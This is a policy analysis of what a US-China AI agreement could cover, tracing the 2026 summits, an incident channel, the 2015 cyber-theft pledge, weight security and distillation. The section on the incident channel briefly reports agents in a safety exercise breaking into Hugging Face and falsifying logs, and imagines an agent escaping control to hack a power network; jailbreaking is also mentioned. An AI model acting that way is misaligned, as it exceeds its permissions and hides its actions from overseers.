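# What a US-China AI agreement could cover: model theft, publication, catching up and dangerous cyber releases

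## What Washington and Beijing have agreed so far

The United States and China opened an official dialogue on artificial intelligence (AI) in 2026. They have agreed to set up a line to warn each other of serious AI incidents, and President Donald Trump says that he and President Xi Jinping will set "joint guardrails" for the technology. Neither government has published any agreed limits on stealing models, publishing them, building computing power or releasing tools for cyberattacks.

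An agreement that sets limits could contain four pledges. Each government could promise not to steal the weights of the other country's leading AI models. Each could promise to keep the most capable models built on its territory from being released for anyone to download. The country that is behind, currently China, could promise not to race to match the leading closed models, above all by not building the computing power needed to do so. Both could promise not to release models with dangerous hacking abilities.

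These pledges depend on a few technical terms. A model's weights are the numbers it has learned in training. They are stored in a file, and anyone who has the file can run the model and alter it, for instance so that it no longer refuses harmful requests. A frontier model is one of the most capable at a given time. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights, and everyone else uses the model through the developer's service. An open-weight model has weights that anyone may download, and the developer cannot take them back once people have copied them.

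Compute is the computing power that developers use to train and run models, and it comes from specialised chips. Export controls are government rules on which chips, tools, services or models may go to which foreign users. Washington uses them to limit the AI chips that Chinese companies can buy. The two governments' announcements on AI so far are at most political commitments, which are public but not legally binding promises between governments.

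### Geneva and the nuclear statement, 2024

American and Chinese officials held talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, while Joe Biden was president. They agreed that AI brings opportunities and serious risks, but issued no joint statement and started no joint project, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*. Washington called the talks "candid and constructive", and Beijing called them "in-depth, professional, and constructive".

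The one concrete result came six months later, in November 2024, when Biden and Xi agreed that the decision to use nuclear weapons must stay under human control. The newsletter article *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* (2026) credits the Geneva talks with producing that agreement. The agreement covers only that decision and leaves open what AI may do elsewhere in the systems that detect an attack and carry orders to the forces. According to the same article, Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University considers a total ban on AI in those systems unrealistic. He would rather have the two governments work out detailed red lines and bring in Britain, France and Russia.

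After Geneva the official talks on AI risks stopped for two years.

### Beijing, May 2026

Trump's visit to China from 13 to 15 May 2026 restarted the two governments' talks on AI. On 14 May, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that the delegations were discussing guardrails and would set up a protocol of best practices to keep non-state actors from exploiting the most powerful models (Lawder 2026, *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*). Semafor quotes him as saying the aim was to "make sure nonstate actors don't get a hold of these models". He also counted the coming talks on "AI protocols" among the visit's three most important achievements.

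Taken literally, such a protocol would partly cover two of the four pledges, those on publication and theft. Criminals and terrorists can download an open-weight model like anyone else, so a serious effort to keep the strongest models from them would have to address publication. It would also have to address theft by criminal groups, though the protocol would not cover theft by a government's own intelligence service. Nobody has published a text of the protocol, and the word "protocol" does not appear in China's list of results from the next summit.

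The official accounts of the Beijing summit contain less about AI than Bessent's remarks. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) of 17 May lists 200 Boeing aircraft, farm purchases of at least $17 billion a year and two new boards for trade and investment, but does not mention AI. Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said on 19 May that the two presidents had held "constructive exchanges" on AI, and South China Morning Post (2026) reported that a formal dialogue would follow. News aggregators have since carried reports that the summit produced a "signed pact" on AI. These reports are doubtful, because the White House would very likely have included such a pact in a list detailed enough to cover poultry imports.

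Bessent expected the dialogue to begin within four to eight weeks, but it took about four months. In July, Asia Times (2026) still expected the risks of frontier models and intellectual property protection to lead the agenda when Xi came to Washington.

### Washington, September 2026

The AI dialogue began within the trade talks. American and Chinese trade teams met in New York and Washington from 20 to 23 September, and their heads, Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng, held the dialogue's first session, according to China's commerce ministry in Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*. Because the same officials negotiate tariffs and AI, AI gets senior attention, but a breakdown in the trade talks could also disrupt the dialogue.

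Bessent had by then proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security (Associated Press, *US Proposes AI Incident Alert System in Talks With China*, 2026). The presidents then met but reached no formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, *Before the first AI crisis*, 2026). Each government did include a short passage on AI in its list of results. Washington published its list late on 25 September. Beijing's followed a day later in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), where AI is the seventh of eight points.

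The American wording below is from the White House document, as reported in AFP's *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026) and Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026).

| | White House, as AFP and Berkowitz report it | China, in Xinhua |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | "US-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
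| Purpose | to exchange views on risks and benefits | to exchange views on risks and benefits |
| Next exchange | by November | in November 2026 |
| Incidents | a "bilateral communication channel" for SI incidents | a "bilateral communication channel" for AI incidents |
| The term "super intelligence" | both leaders agreed to use it | absent |

The two versions match in substance but use different terms for the technology. Trump prefers "super intelligence" to "artificial intelligence" and said that Xi liked it too. Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* reports that China's foreign ministry replied that it "respects the US side's wording", but kept using "AI". The difference could cause trouble in a binding clause, though it is harmless in a plan to hold talks. Many people use "superintelligence" only for systems far beyond human ability, so a government that wanted to stay silent about an accident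 with a lesser system could argue that the clause did not cover it.

None of the four pledges appears in China's eight points, or in the passages on AI that AFP and Berkowitz report from the American list. China's list also omits intellectual property, despite the forecast in July. The modest result was in line with what Trump wrote before the summit. He said that super intelligence would be a big topic but that he wanted "to leave it exactly where it is", and that China's position was the same. VOA, the US government's international broadcaster, reported the assessments of several specialists. One of them, Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thought that the September results might be close to the most the two countries could agree on. In his view, the United States leads and China is near enough to believe that it can catch up, so neither has much reason to accept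 limits.

### What the incident channel is for

The channel is the only new mechanism to come out of the three summits besides the dialogue itself. It is meant to stop an accident from turning into a confrontation. If an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks on its own, escaped its operator's control in one country and broke into a power company's network in the other, the victims would see a foreign cyberattack. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University warned in May that one government could mistake a malfunction for a deliberate attack in this way. A quick message from the agent's country of origin could prevent retaliation and might help the victims shut the agent out.

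Similar incidents have already been reported. VOA cites a Reuters report that, during a safety exercise, nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, and tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs. Australia later reported that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal.

Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that for the channel to work, each government would first need domestic rules requiring AI companies to report serious incidents to it. The two governments would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before one notifies the other. They would probably also need technical staff for this work, either in their existing AI safety institutes or in new regulatory bodies.

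Specialists already differ on what should trigger a notification. Triolo would expect one whenever an autonomous agent gains unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the two sides to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental AI-driven attack that shuts down a hospital. The Hugging Face break-in would clearly meet Triolo's threshold but might well fall below Chan's. A low threshold would require the staff to handle many minor alerts, each of which exposes something about a company's systems, while a high one may mean that the warning comes only after the damage.

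Melanie Sisson, also at Brookings, separates accidents during AI research from deliberate attacks that use AI. The channel seems better suited to accidents, since a government that had ordered an attack would be unlikely to announce it. A government could still use the channel to deny involvement in an attack, or to ask the other side for help against criminals. Sisson adds that the two leaders should learn quickly of any incident affecting nuclear command systems, which technical staff could not ensure without a direct way to alert them.

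Washington and Beijing have not publicly settled any of this. Berkowitz noted in September that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel and what each side would tell the other. These questions were still open two months later. According to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026), Bessent wanted either side to be able to send prompt warnings about its own models, but public statements did not specify which office would receive them or what would happen next. A useful warning has to describe what the system did and how it got in, and those details may reveal the abilities of a closed model. Triolo thinks the channel could remain useful when relations are tense if the two sides find a way to protect sensitive information.

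The AI channel could be unavailable in the kind of crisis the two governments designed it for if Beijing treated it like the two militaries' separate crisis line. Beijing suspended that line in August 2022 after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. The governments agreed in November 2023 to reopen it but used it little, according to UA.News' *US and China agree to develop crisis communication*. Defence officials met in Washington on 2 and 3 November 2026 to work on better arrangements.

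### Shenzhen, November 2026

Before the third summit, Bessent raised expectations slightly. In a speech on 10 November, he said the two sides expected to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in command of the technology. He also told listeners to "harbor no illusions" about the differences between the two countries, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). On 16 November, three days before the presidents met, the US Commerce Department tightened its chip controls again.

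Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, alongside the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. Three differing accounts of what they agreed on AI have come out since.

The Chinese account is the most guarded. In Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi says the two countries should strengthen communication and coordination to guard against AI safety risks and ensure that AI "always remains under human control". The presidents also agreed to draw up an action plan for the relationship as a whole, rather than for AI specifically. The account doesn't mention guardrails or a military rule. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* noted at the time that Washington had not yet published its own account, so the American version comes from what two men told journalists the next day.

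Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that involve AI, and that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions" (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). If his account is right, the understanding goes well beyond the 2024 nuclear statement, but it lacks the definitions that would give it force. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, a Czech report on the interview, asks whether a commander could approve a whole operation once or would have to confirm each strike. Bessent did not explain. China's foreign ministry spoke of human control without naming any limit on military systems, which is compatible with his claim but does not confirm it.

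Trump went further at a White House briefing the same day. He said super intelligence "may be too super", and so "President Xi and I agree that we're going to do some joint guardrails". This was a change of tone, as he had long argued that regulation would help China win. But he was only announcing an intention, and KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) pointed out that he gave no details or date for negotiations. Only a day earlier, he had rejected worldwide rules, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). The two positions are consistent if he wants rules only for the US and China, but he has not said so.

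None of the three accounts mentions theft of weights, publication, limits on compute or the release of cyber capabilities. Bessent's May protocol is still the closest thing to any of the four pledges, and it appears only in his interviews. It is also unclear whether the dialogue held the session due in November. The reports from Shenzhen describe the presidents' meeting but do not mention a separate session led by Bessent and He.

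### The Miami summit, December 2026

As of the start of December, Trump and Xi have one more meeting ahead of them, at the mid-December summit of the Group of 20 (G20) leading economies in Miami. Trade will take up much of the meeting, because the presidents still have to settle tariff cuts on $30 billion of goods in each direction and their trade truce expires on 10 January.

A wider agreement also looks unlikely in Miami, where Britain takes over the G20 presidency from the United States. Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants an international AI safety pact in time for the Manchester summit in November 2027, and he would need the consent of both Washington and Beijing. According to Enikos.gr's *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI*, a Greek summary of Politico's reporting, he is likely to avoid any substantive move in Miami and begin with private talks.

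The latest American step applies only to American companies and does not involve China. In early December, officials met the heads of leading AI developers to follow up on a voluntary September accord under which the companies police themselves. According to iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026), the companies are to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year, and an independent board is to meet by 31 January 2027 to judge whether they have complied.

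## A pledge not to steal model weights

A promise not to steal weights has the closest precedent of the four pledges. In September 2015, Barack Obama and Xi Jinping agreed that neither government would hack companies to take trade secrets for commercial gain. Chinese hacking fell sharply around that time, but the US later accused China of breaking the promise. A pledge on weights would also have to address theft for military use, which the 2015 agreement left open, because the same model can serve a company and an army equally well.

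### What a thief gains and still lacks

Training a frontier model takes enormous computing power and months of experiments, many of which fail. A government that copies the weights gets the model's abilities without doing any of this work. It can run the model where the developer can't see it, without the safeguards (training, filters and monitoring) against harmful requests. It can also search the model for weaknesses, which is useful if the other country's armed forces rely on it.

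IFP, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2026 that American models were about eight months ahead of Chinese ones and warned that theft could quickly erase this lead. It expects foreign governments to try hardest to steal model weights if an American company trains a model that can do AI research by itself, since the thief could use that model to build better ones.

A country that steals a model's weights still needs chips to run it. A model with one trillion weights, at one byte each, takes up about 1,000 gigabytes. Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip, has 80 gigabytes of memory, so holding one copy takes at least 13 of them. Any large government can find a few dozen chips for a team of hackers or weapons researchers. Serving millions of customers, or running thousands of copies as automated researchers, takes far more, and China is short of chips.

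Anthropic's head of national security, Chhabra (2025), told a Senate subcommittee in *Countering China’s Challenge to American AI Leadership* that the best American-designed chips were about four times as capable as the best Chinese ones, and that manufacturers probably made about a hundred times as many of the American chips. Anthropic competes with Chinese developers and wants stricter export controls, so it has an interest in stressing the gap. IFP also favours stricter controls, but it puts the American advantage in available computing power at only about ten to one, because Chinese companies buy, smuggle and rent American chips. Renting would be risky for a thief, who would have to load the stolen model onto computers that someone else operates.

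The weights also leave out much of what the developer knows, including the training data, the training code and the records of failed experiments. Someone who has only the weights can run the model and adapt it, but must still work out how to train its successor. Unless the model can do that research itself, one theft lets a country match the developer for some months, until the developer finishes its next model.

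### Who would be bound

In 2015, the US and Chinese governments agreed not to "conduct or knowingly support" cyber-enabled theft of intellectual property (Conventus Law, 2015). A pledge on model weights in the same words would cover intelligence agencies, armed forces and any contractors a government knowingly backed. A company that stole a model on its own initiative would not break the pledge.

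This would leave a large gap, because the line between state and private hackers is often unclear. *Redline Drawn* (2016), a study by the American security company FireEye, covered 72 hacking groups with suspected links to China. FireEye found that they included government and military units, contractors, patriotic volunteers and criminals. It doubted that the Chinese state directed or supported all of them to the same degree, and often could not tell whether the state had ordered a particular intrusion.

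The case of Linwei Ding shows that insiders raise the same difficulty. Ding, a Chinese national, joined Google as a software engineer in 2019. From May 2022 he spent about a year copying confidential files to his personal cloud account. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* reports more than 500 files, while NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?* reports more than 1,000, the figure in the expanded 2025 indictment. The files covered the chips, networking equipment and software Google uses to train large AI models.

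While Ding was still at Google, a Chinese start-up called Rongshu offered him the post of chief technology officer. In 2023 he founded a company called Zhisuan and circulated a document that proposed to "replicate and upgrade" Google's computing platform. Prosecutors said that an intern used Ding's Google badge while Ding was in China, to make it look as if he was at work.

A jury convicted Ding in January 2026 on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty Of Economic Espionage*. On 20 August, Judge Vince Chhabria threw out all seven espionage counts, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). Those counts required proof that Ding knew or intended that his actions would benefit the Chinese government, and the judge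 found too little evidence of this for the period from May 2022 to April 2023. Ding did not apply to a Chinese government talent programme until later in 2023. Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* reports that the judge described the theft as "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble".

The trade-secret convictions stood. On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, above the standard range of zero to six months. Ding must also serve two years of supervised release and pay nearly $190,000 in restitution, according to Miller (2026), *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*.

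Google cooperated with investigators, and prosecutors had an 11-day trial to make their case. A government that accused the other of breaking a state-only pledge would often have weaker evidence, though it would not have to meet a criminal court's standard of proof.

The drafters could close part of the gap by giving each government a duty to act against thieves on its own territory. The 2015 documents contain the beginnings of such a duty. The *Outcome list of President Xi Jinping's state visit to the United States* (2015), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, provides that "states and companies" should not use illegal methods to gain commercial benefits from technology. The American fact sheet, excerpted in Akin Gump's *China-U.S. Agreement on Cyber-Theft for Commercial Gain*, commits each government to cooperate when the other asks for help investigating cybercrime, as far as its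 national laws allow.

A weights pledge could turn this into a firm promise to prosecute theft and to ban companies from knowingly running stolen models. The ban may prove more valuable than the prosecutions, because it would apply even when nobody can establish who took the weights, and it would remove much of the commercial reward for stealing them.

### Weights only, or also code and research secrets

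A pledge that covered only weights would not have applied to Ding's case, which involved secrets about Google's hardware and software. Including such material would make the pledge more complete but less clear.

A pledge not to steal weights is a clear rule because weights are an identifiable file with one owner, and nobody ends up with an exact copy by coincidence. Research secrets are much harder to define. Engineers take ideas with them when they change jobs, and two laboratories may discover the same training method independently. If the pledge covered everything a developer considers confidential, the governments could end up arguing over ordinary hiring.

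However, a thief who steals only the weights still lacks the code and research records. A country with all three could run the stolen model and also train its successor. A workable compromise would be for the pledge to cover each frontier model's weights, the code that trained it and the records of its training runs. Trade-secret law would continue to protect the rest. The drafters would also have to say whether theft includes distillation, in which a developer trains its own model on another model's answers.

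The best-known sentence in the 2015 US-China commitments covers only theft by computer. Ding was an employee with legitimate access to Google's network, so an American company's lawyers might have to argue about whether his copying was "cyber-enabled". China's outcome list contains a second clause, on the misappropriation of trade secrets, that does not mention computers. A pledge on weights could be equally broad, so that bribing an employee would break it just as hacking would.

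### The 2015 commitment

The hardest choice is whether to ban all theft of weights or only theft for commercial use. In 2015 the two governments chose the narrower rule.

By then, Washington had spent more than two years building pressure. In February 2013 a report now associated with FireEye traced years of theft from companies to Unit 61398 of the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces. In May 2014 the Justice Department indicted five PLA officers, the first time it had charged foreign government personnel with commercial hacking. In April 2015 Obama signed an order that allowed sanctions on hackers who stole trade secrets, and by late summer newspapers were reporting that his officials were preparing sanctions on Chinese companies.

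Obama announced the agreement on 25 September 2015, during Xi's state visit. It prohibited theft "with the intent of providing competitive advantages to companies or commercial sectors", so it did not cover traditional espionage. In the transcript at The American Presidency Project, Obama says that the United States does not engage in economic cyber-espionage for commercial gain, so by its own account it gave up nothing. He also threatened sanctions if the hacking continued, according to *Obama announces 'understanding' with China's Xi on cyber theft but remains wary* (Spetalnick and Martina, 2015).

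Rennack and Theohary's *U.S.-China Cyber Agreement* lists three other commitments that came with the promise: to respond promptly to requests for help against malicious cyber activity, to work on international norms and to set up a high-level dialogue. The dialogue was to meet twice a year and review how quickly and how well each side answered the other's requests, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Chinese President Xi’s September 2015 State Visit*.

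#### Whether intrusions fell

Chinese cyber intrusions fell a great deal. FireEye counted the networks that 72 groups it tracked had broken into each month from early 2013. According to FCW's *Chinese cyber espionage drops steadily, report says* (2016), the count fell from more than 70 in April 2014 to fewer than five in May 2016. Nine months after the agreement, Reuters' *Chinese Economic Cyber-Espionage Plummets in U.S* (2016) reported that, according to security executives and government advisers, China "appears to be abiding" by its promise.

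It is hard to credit the promise with the whole decline, which began in mid-2014, more than a year before Obama and Xi agreed anything. Dark Reading's *China Still Successfully Hacking US, But Less* gives a count of 40 for July 2015, and Lawfare reads FireEye's chart as showing fewer than ten a month from that autumn. The count therefore fell by about 30 in the 15 months to July 2015, and by at least another 30 within a few months of the summit.

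Several explanations compete:

- Xi was reorganising the armed forces and bringing their hacking units under central control. His anti-corruption campaign also punished officers who used state resources for their own ends, which may have stopped some theft for private clients.
- Public reports had exposed the hackers' tools and identities, and at least one group replaced its tools after such a report.
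- American pressure was growing. MIT Technology Review's *The Decline in Chinese Cyberattacks* discusses the 2014 indictments as a possible cause and describes officials in the Obama administration who took the decline as proof that their approach had worked.
- The hackers may have become better at hiding. FireEye sees mainly the networks of its own customers, so more careful intrusions could have dropped out of its count.

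FireEye concluded that the agreement was one point in a longer change, and suggested that China may have held back before Xi's visit to avoid bad publicity. That seems right for the first part of the decline, which began too early for the September 2015 promise to have caused it. The second part coincided with both the threat of sanctions and the summit, and the monthly figures cannot separate their effects. At most, the record supports the conclusion that the promise helped while a credible threat backed it.

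FireEye's figures also count intrusions into public and private organisations for any purpose, whereas the promise covered only theft for commercial advantage. After September 2015, FireEye still saw 13 groups break into corporate networks in the United States, Europe and Japan. In April and May 2016, three of them broke into the networks of four firms in the semiconductor business, but FireEye did not observe them taking data.

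#### How long it lasted

The better behaviour lasted perhaps two years. In March 2018 the Office of the US Trade Representative (USTR) accused China of violating the agreement, in a report that helped justify tariffs on Chinese goods. The State Department was more cautious, saying in July only that it was "monitoring" China's commitment, according to Mitchell (2018), in *State Dept. 'monitoring China's adherence' to '15 agreement on espionage*. By November USTR claimed that Chinese cyber-theft had grown more frequent and more sophisticated since its March findings, as quoted in FreightWaves' *USTR*. USTR was arguing for tariffs at the time, so it had reason to make the strongest case it could. These accusations show when Washington stopped accepting that China was keeping its word, but the hacking could have resumed earlier.

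#### Why the commercial limit would fail for weights

The 2015 rule depended on the thief's intention, which was hard to determine even with older technology. FireEye often found hackers collecting data, such as designs for navigation systems, that could serve military, security and economic ends equally. It could not identify the kind of espionage without seeing how the thieves used the data.

Nearly every theft of model weights would be of this kind. The same weights can be used to write software for a bank, look for flaws in a power company's network and sort intelligence reports. Chhabra told the Senate that Chinese policy channels commercial AI into military and intelligence work, and he urged American agencies to use American companies' best models. Either government could therefore say that it had copied a model for national defence, and the other could not rebut this under a pledge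 with the 2015 limit.

A useful pledge would have to forbid copying the other side's weights for any purpose. The accuser would then only have to show that the other government had taken them. This rule would also require far more of both governments than the 2015 promise did, because each would give up a form of espionage it regards as legitimate.

### How well developers protect weights

Any pledge would work alongside the developers' own security. The usual scale for measuring that security comes from *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 study by RAND, an American research institute. It defines five security levels by the attackers a developer could probably stop.

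| Level | Attackers whom the developer can probably stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | amateurs |
| SL2 | professionals who try their luck at many targets |
| SL3 | organised cybercriminals and insiders |
| SL4 | leading state hacking organisations in their standard operations |
| SL5 | the most capable states in their highest-priority operations |

A pledge between Washington and Beijing would concern the kinds of attackers in the last two rows. IFP judged in 2026 that well-resourced state hackers could steal weights and that AI companies could not prevent it, which would put the companies below SL4. This is one think tank's overall assessment, without test results for individual companies, and some developers are probably better protected than others. But it is consistent with the state of policy. The US government's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for official guidance on protecting weights,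 and a year later IFP was still urging agencies to write it.

RAND has drawn up guidelines for data centres at SL4 and SL5. IFP cites RAND's estimate that a small trial facility would cost $37 million to $50 million and a larger one $277 million to $345 million, so money is unlikely to be the main obstacle for companies that build frontier models. But strict security slows down the researchers who work with the weights every day, and a company that accepts the delay may fall behind competitors that don't.

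One relatively simple protection is to limit how fast data can leave the computers that hold the weights. At 1 gigabit per second, copying the 1 TB model (8 trillion bits) takes about 2.2 hours. At 10 megabits per second, it takes a little over nine days, which gives security staff more time to notice the transfer and stop it.

Such a limit need not hamper the developer's service much, because answers are tiny compared with the model. A 500-word answer is about 3 kilobytes, so a 10-megabit-per-second connection could still carry about 400 answers every second, though a large service would need more capacity. The limit is useful only if someone is watching the traffic. It must also apply to all connections together, because ten connections at that speed would cut the time needed to copy the model from nine days to about 22 hours.

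Slow connections give research secrets almost no protection. Prosecutors in the Ding case showed the jury more than 2,000 pages of confidential material. As plain text, it would pass through the slower connection in about five seconds. Developers can make weights physically awkward to steal, but to protect code and documents they have to rely on access rules, staff monitoring and the law. This is a reason to include training code in the pledge, even though violations would be harder to prove.

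### What each country would gain and give up

The United States would gain more from the pledge at first, because its leading developers keep their best weights closed and its lead depends partly on keeping them that way. IFP argues that a secure lead would also make it easier for American companies to move computing power from the race for better models to safety research. The pledge could help with that if it reduced the fear of theft. Spending less on security because of the pledge would be a mistake, though, since the 2015 experience suggests that compliance can fade within a few years, and the pledge would do nothing about thieves from other countries.

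China would give up one way of catching up with the United States. Outsiders cannot tell how much that is worth to Beijing, because its intelligence services do not disclose successful thefts and the best-documented theft of American AI secrets did not involve weights. Stealing weights becomes more valuable as American models improve. It would be most valuable if one of those models could automate AI research, which is also when China would be most tempted to break its promise.

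In return, China would get the same protection for its own closed models. That protection is worth less today because Chinese developers publish the weights of many of their strongest models, so nobody needs to steal those. It would be worth more if those developers began keeping their best models closed.

Whichever country is ahead, a pledge not to steal weights would help both keep frontier models from non-state actors, which is Bessent's aim. A government that steals a model creates a second copy outside the developer's security, and criminals could steal that copy too.

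The intelligence services of both countries would probably resist a ban on copying weights for any purpose. The American services could easily accept the 2015 promise because it prohibited something that Washington said they did not do, but this ban would restrict them too. If the PLA used a closed model to plan operations, the surest way for American analysts to learn its abilities and weaknesses would be to obtain the model and test it. Chinese analysts would have the same reason to obtain models used by the Pentagon. IFP calls for better protection of American weights, but it also wants US intelligence agencies to collect more information on foreign AI development.

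The drafters could reduce this resistance by banning only the copying of the listed files. Spies could still try to find out what a model can do, how many chips it runs on and who uses it. The drafters could also exempt models that a military builds for itself. This exemption would be easier to apply than the 2015 test of intent, because it depends on who made the model and not on why someone took it. But armed forces often adapt commercial models, and a stolen military version would contain most of the commercial original, so the exemption would have to be limited to models that the military trained from scratch.

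### Whether a promise not to spy is worth anything

Sceptics in 2015 saw the agreement as a diplomatic formality that would not end state-sponsored theft that had gone on for years. Their doubts apply equally to a pledge not to steal weights. Spying is secret, governments routinely deny it, and a pledge would be unlikely to stop an intelligence service that believed a stolen model would decide a future war.

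A promise does, however, give the injured government a basis for accusations and sanctions. If China had pledged not to steal model weights, it could not answer an American complaint by saying that all great powers spy, and would have to dispute the facts instead. FCW called the 2015 agreement a rare public acknowledgement of the issue by the Chinese government. When USTR made its case in 2018, it could cite Xi's commitment as well as American law.

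A promise makes punishment easier to justify to allies and to the public, but a government must still be willing to punish and able to show who took the weights. The United States had indicted PLA officers and authorised sanctions before any promise existed, and its 2018 tariffs rested on many other complaints. If USTR's statement of November 2018 was right, accusing China of breaking the promise did not restore compliance.

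A pledge can also change what happens inside the government that makes it. If Xi has publicly prohibited the theft of weights, a military unit or contractor that steals them on its own initiative embarrasses him and risks punishment. His campaign to bring China's hackers under central control was already under way in 2015, and the promise gave commanders another reason to rein in units that hacked companies for profit. A ban on stealing weights could similarly restrain freelancers and ambitious officials. It would have much less effect on an operation Xi himself had approved.

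## Whether copying a model through its answers counts as theft

A developer can copy many of a model's abilities without obtaining its weights by training its own model on the other model's answers, a technique known as distillation. American officials accuse Chinese companies of doing this on an industrial scale, while China's government calls the technique normal industry practice. If a pledge against theft did not mention distillation, each government could decide for itself whether the pledge covered it.

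### How distillation works

Engineers call the stronger model the teacher and the weaker one the student. The student's developer gathers questions in a field where it wants the student to improve, such as programming. It sends them to the teacher, throws out the poor answers and trains the student on the rest. For each word of an answer, the training software slightly adjusts the student's weights to make the student more likely to produce that word after the ones before it. After thousands of examples, the student handles new questions of the same kind much as the teacher would.

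*China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, a Reuters investigation published in The Straits Times, describes a typical case. In 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model and translated them with a smaller OpenAI model. They used the resulting 10,750 examples in two languages to train a model from Alibaba's Qwen family.

Training a student model on a teacher model's answers does not copy the teacher's weights. The student starts with its own weights, often far fewer of them, and its developer sees only the teacher's text. Imitating that text does not reveal the teacher's weights, because very different sets of weights can produce similar answers.

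A teacher model can also grade the student's answers. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reports that DeepSeek had Anthropic's Claude models grade answers. Such grades can steer a student's training even if it never sees an answer written by the teacher. A clause on distillation would have to specify whether this grading counts as distillation.

### How much ability passes over

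*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a paper by the Chinese developer DeepSeek, contains one of the clearest measurements of how training on a larger model's answers compares with training without them. DeepSeek used its large R1 model to prepare about 800,000 examples and trained several smaller models on them, including a Qwen model with 32 billion weights. For comparison, it trained another copy of that Qwen model without R1's examples, using reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and software rewards correct answers.

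| Model | Competition mathematics (AIME 2024) | Graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond) |
|---|---|---|
| R1, the teacher | 79.8% | 71.5% |
| Qwen 32B, distilled from R1 | 72.6% | 62.1% |
| Qwen 32B, reinforcement learning only | 47.0% | 55.0% |

In mathematics, distillation closed almost four-fifths of the gap between R1 and the model trained without a teacher. In science it closed less than half, probably because science questions depend more on stored knowledge, and a small model can store less. DeepSeek was copying its own model and could see all of R1's reasoning, so an outsider would usually do worse.

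Even a few examples can help. In *s1* (2025), Muennighoff, Yang, Shi and colleagues, a largely American team, trained another 32-billion-weight Qwen model on just 1,000 questions with reasoning and answers from Google's Gemini. This raised its score from 8 to 15 of the 30 AIME problems, before the team added a technique that made it reason for longer. A test of 30 problems gives only a rough measure, and the model had probably learned most of the mathematics before this training. But the result suggests that a limit on the number of answers a rival may collect would have to be very low to prevent any gain.

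Safeguards transfer much less reliably than skills, because the student learns to refuse harmful requests only if its developer trains it to. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), distillation in the company's own tests helped the student acquire dangerous biological and cyber abilities even when the copied answers contained little on those subjects. Anthropic published no figures for these tests, so outsiders cannot judge how large the effect was.

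Distillation mainly helps developers follow closely behind the leading companies. The Shanghai researchers themselves warned that relying on it too much could leave developers waiting for other companies' breakthroughs. Developers who use distillation still need chips to train and run their own models.

### The American accusation

In a memorandum of 23 April 2026 known as NSTM-4, the White House accused foreign entities based mainly in China of "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns to distill U.S. frontier AI systems", as quoted in Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*. Michael Kratsios, director of the Office of Science and Technology Policy, signed the memorandum. The campaigns allegedly use networks of proxy accounts and jailbreaking, which means wording requests to get around a model's safeguards.

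According to Digital Policy Alert's *White House Office of Science and Technology Policy issued memorandum*, the memorandum acknowledges that the resulting models do not fully reproduce the originals but perform comparably on some tests at lower cost. Kratsios promised to share information with American companies, help them coordinate, and develop best practices with them. He promised only to explore ways of holding foreign actors accountable.

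Most of the public numbers come from Anthropic. OpenAI made similar allegations in a February letter to lawmakers, accusing China of "appropriating and repackaging American innovation", according to Michigan Public (2026). The table gives Anthropic's counts of exchanges, where an exchange is one request to Claude and its answer.

| Company | Alleged in February 2026 | Alleged in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
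| Alibaba | – | over 151 million, May to July |
| Moonshot AI | over 3.4 million | over 23 million, May to July |
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | over 12.1 million in 14 days |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | no count |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | – | over 3.4 million in 17 days |
| Xiaomi | – | over 400,000 in 20 days |

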